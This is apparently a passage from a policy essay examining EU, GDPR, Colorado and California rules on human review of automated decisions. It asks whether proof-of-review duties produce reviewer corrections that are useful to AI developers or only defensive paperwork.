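Very little of this is legally binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties. It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation. According to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hotel chain's, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 26 doesn't require deployers to keep logs or report anything.

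Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the monitoring duties in Article 72 and the incident-reporting duties as applying since August 2, 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. But Article 72 monitoring is supposed to show whether a system still meets requirements such as those in Articles 12 and 14, which don't apply yet. Probably few providers are collecting reviewers' corrections because of it.

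Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organizations to disclose when AI generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to do this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. A town council could publish an AI-drafted flood warning without a label, as long as someone had reviewed it and the council took editorial responsibility.

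The exemption gives organizations a reason to review, but the article doesn't require them to store the draft or show what the reviewer changed. The exemption could also make developers' work slightly harder, because a developer who collects public text for training would see no notice on the council's page and might mistake a model's wording for a person's.

### GDPR Article 22 and Uber's drivers

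The GDPR, an older European law, already makes some companies show that their human review is real. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

The GDPR's restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies could try to avoid it by having a person sign off on each decision. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. The guidelines say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also say that the company should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment. That record describes the review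 procedure and needn't contain anything about a particular decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in April 2023 to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because its employees had investigated. The court found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

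The company therefore lost because it could not show enough about its review. If the employees had looked at much, a stored record of what each one had looked at would have been obvious evidence to produce. Companies that rely on human review thus have a reason to keep better records than Article 22 expressly requires.

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, makes this burden of proof explicit. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and several other services. Output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

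An outsider can rarely tell whether a score affected the outcome, and an employer has an interest in denying it. New York City's earlier law on hiring software left employers to judge whether their tools had enough influence to be covered. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted the required audit. They couldn't tell which of the others were breaking the law and which had concluded that it didn't apply.

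On November 19, 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules that Staney (2026) quotes at length in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. The evidence can also include a decision that went against the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews the candidates and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without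 looking at anything else can't rebut it.

Business groups objected to earlier versions. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption in the October draft went beyond the statute. The statute expressly lets the attorney general adopt presumptions, but that doesn't settle how broad they can be.

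An employer can also skip the rebuttal, accept that its tool is covered, send the required notices and never collect evidence about how its recruiters decide. This may well be cheaper for a large employer that rejects thousands of applicants.

A covered employer must also offer rejected applicants "meaningful human review" on request, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. Under the adopted rules, the employer has 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist". The review gives developers a second judgment made without the software's help, which is much better evidence than a click on "approve". But only rejected applicants who ask will get a review, so these judgments have the same selection problem as insurance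 appeals.

An idea from the drafting process would have avoided that. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put out for comment several standards, including one that would let employers rebut the presumption by showing a judgment recorded before anyone saw the AI output, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). If a recruiter rated 50 applicants before seeing the model's scores, a developer could compare the scores with 50 independent ratings. Employers can already work this way, and doing so would presumably help them prove that a review was independent.

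#### What reaches the developer

Colorado's statute doesn't require the employer to send any of this to the developer. As in the EU, information flows from the seller of the tool to the deployer. The seller must describe the tool's limitations and the kinds of data used to train it, and give instructions for meaningful human review where that applies. Employers must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and notes on mitigation. Version identifiers would help match errors to models, but the list doesn't include reviewers' reasons or corrections.

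This statute, too, can treat the seller of a tool differently from the maker of the general model inside it. A company isn't a developer under the statute if someone else built its component into a covered tool without the company's actual knowledge.

The liability rules could still give sellers a reason to ask for review records. In a discrimination case, the developer and deployer are each liable in proportion to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own acts to the other. A seller might therefore want records showing that recruiters ignored its instructions, and the employer might not want to hand them over for the same reason.

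The law would not cover most of the cases described earlier. It excludes tools that an individual uses solely to translate or draft material for human review in administrative work. It exempts many health care organizations except in employment decisions. It also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if a state law on algorithms already covers them. Staney reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

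### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's narrower law, Senate Bill 947, on September 30, 2026, and it applies from July 1, 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes its main terms. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

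An analysis for the California Legislature, written before the bill passed, describes the reviewer's job as an independent investigation. Supporting information could include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and witness interviews.

Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for 40 idle minutes, and the supervisor learns from a colleague that the conveyor belt had broken down. The employer then can't use the flag. The developer could learn from a record of this why the software was wrong, and that it needs data on equipment failures. Without that data, the correction would be ungrounded, like a lab result added by a doctor.

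But the law seems likely to produce the most paperwork when a reviewer upholds the system's output. The employer must send a written notice after relying primarily on the system to discipline or dismiss someone, and the notice must state that a person corroborated the output. The worker whose conveyor belt broke down isn't disciplined and gets no notice. Unless employers also keep records of the flags they drop, the records will contain mostly outputs that a reviewer found evidence to support. The instruction to corroborate may skew the records further, since a reviewer who is told to corroborate a flag will tend to look for evidence in its favour.

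Reviewers may have the power to override an automated decision without ever using it. SmarterArticles describes a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the process. In roughly a year, it dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse, which had about 2,500 workers. Judging the supervisors' role would require knowing how many dismissals they had stopped.

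California also has new privacy rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement, and set a test for what counts as involvement. The legal tests overlap a good deal:

| Law | What the reviewer needs | What the company gains by showing it |
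|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the authorities interpret it | Authority and competence to change the decision, and a look at all relevant data | The restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't apply |
| California's privacy rules | Knowledge of how to interpret the output, an analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
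| Colorado's presumption | An independent review of substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise | The tool may fall outside the law |
| California's SB 947 | Other information that corroborates the output | The employer may act on the output |

All of these tests require the reviewer to look at something besides the AI's output, which would rule out Cigna's 1.2-second sign-offs, but none requires the company to measure what share of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch. A recruiter could satisfy Colorado's test by reading in good faith for an hour and still miss most of the software's mistakes.

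### Better records or better paperwork?

Having to prove review could improve the data, because reviewers might write down reasons, spend longer on each case and record disagreements that they would otherwise have let go. But they could also learn to write records to satisfy auditors. Colorado's rules count a decision against the software as evidence of real review, so an employer has a reason to want some disagreements on file. The easiest to produce are minor ones, such as swapping the fifth and sixth names on a shortlist when the two candidates are about equally good.

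Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and recruiters override 30. The employer then introduces a form for recording evidence of review, and overrides rise to 80. The extra 50 could come from closer reading or from recruiters overriding at random, and the difference matters a great deal to a developer.

| | Before the form | After, with closer reading | After, with token changes |
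|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 24 | 64 | 28 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 6 | 16 | 52 |
| Share of overrides that fix an error | 80% | 80% | 35% |

Each of the 80 overrides would have a written reason, so the log might look much the same for both outcomes. In the second outcome, a developer who trained on the overrides would teach the model the wrong answer about two times in three.

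There is no direct evidence yet on which is more likely under these laws. Colorado's and California's rules haven't taken effect, and the AI Act's high-risk duties are a year away, so nobody can compare records from before and after they apply.

Laboratory research gives some support to the hopeful view. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people working with an automated aid made fewer errors from over-relying on it when they knew they would be held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for paperwork is different, however. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by Lerner and Tetlock, concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to someone who cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who already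 know the audience's views tend to shift toward them. Colorado's rules are public, so employers know what the attorney general expects.

The best workplace evidence that reviewers write to satisfy auditors comes from the Irvine clinicians who edited AI-drafted notes with billing and lawsuits in mind. Recruiters facing a burden of proof would probably behave similarly. They would still correct real errors, but those corrections would be mixed with defensive ones.

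More specific record-keeping duties might help. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules, proposed that employers keep records of what reviewers actually considered. A reviewer could write "I independently considered all relevant information" under any decision, but would find it harder to write "The diploma is equivalent to our level 3 certificate" without opening the application. A developer can also check the second statement against the input.

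An employer could also test which effect the form has by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its offices and planting the same known errors in the queues of both halves. If reviewers in the offices with the form override more recommendations but catch no more of the planted errors, the extra disagreements are probably meant to satisfy the auditor, and a developer should leave them out of training data.
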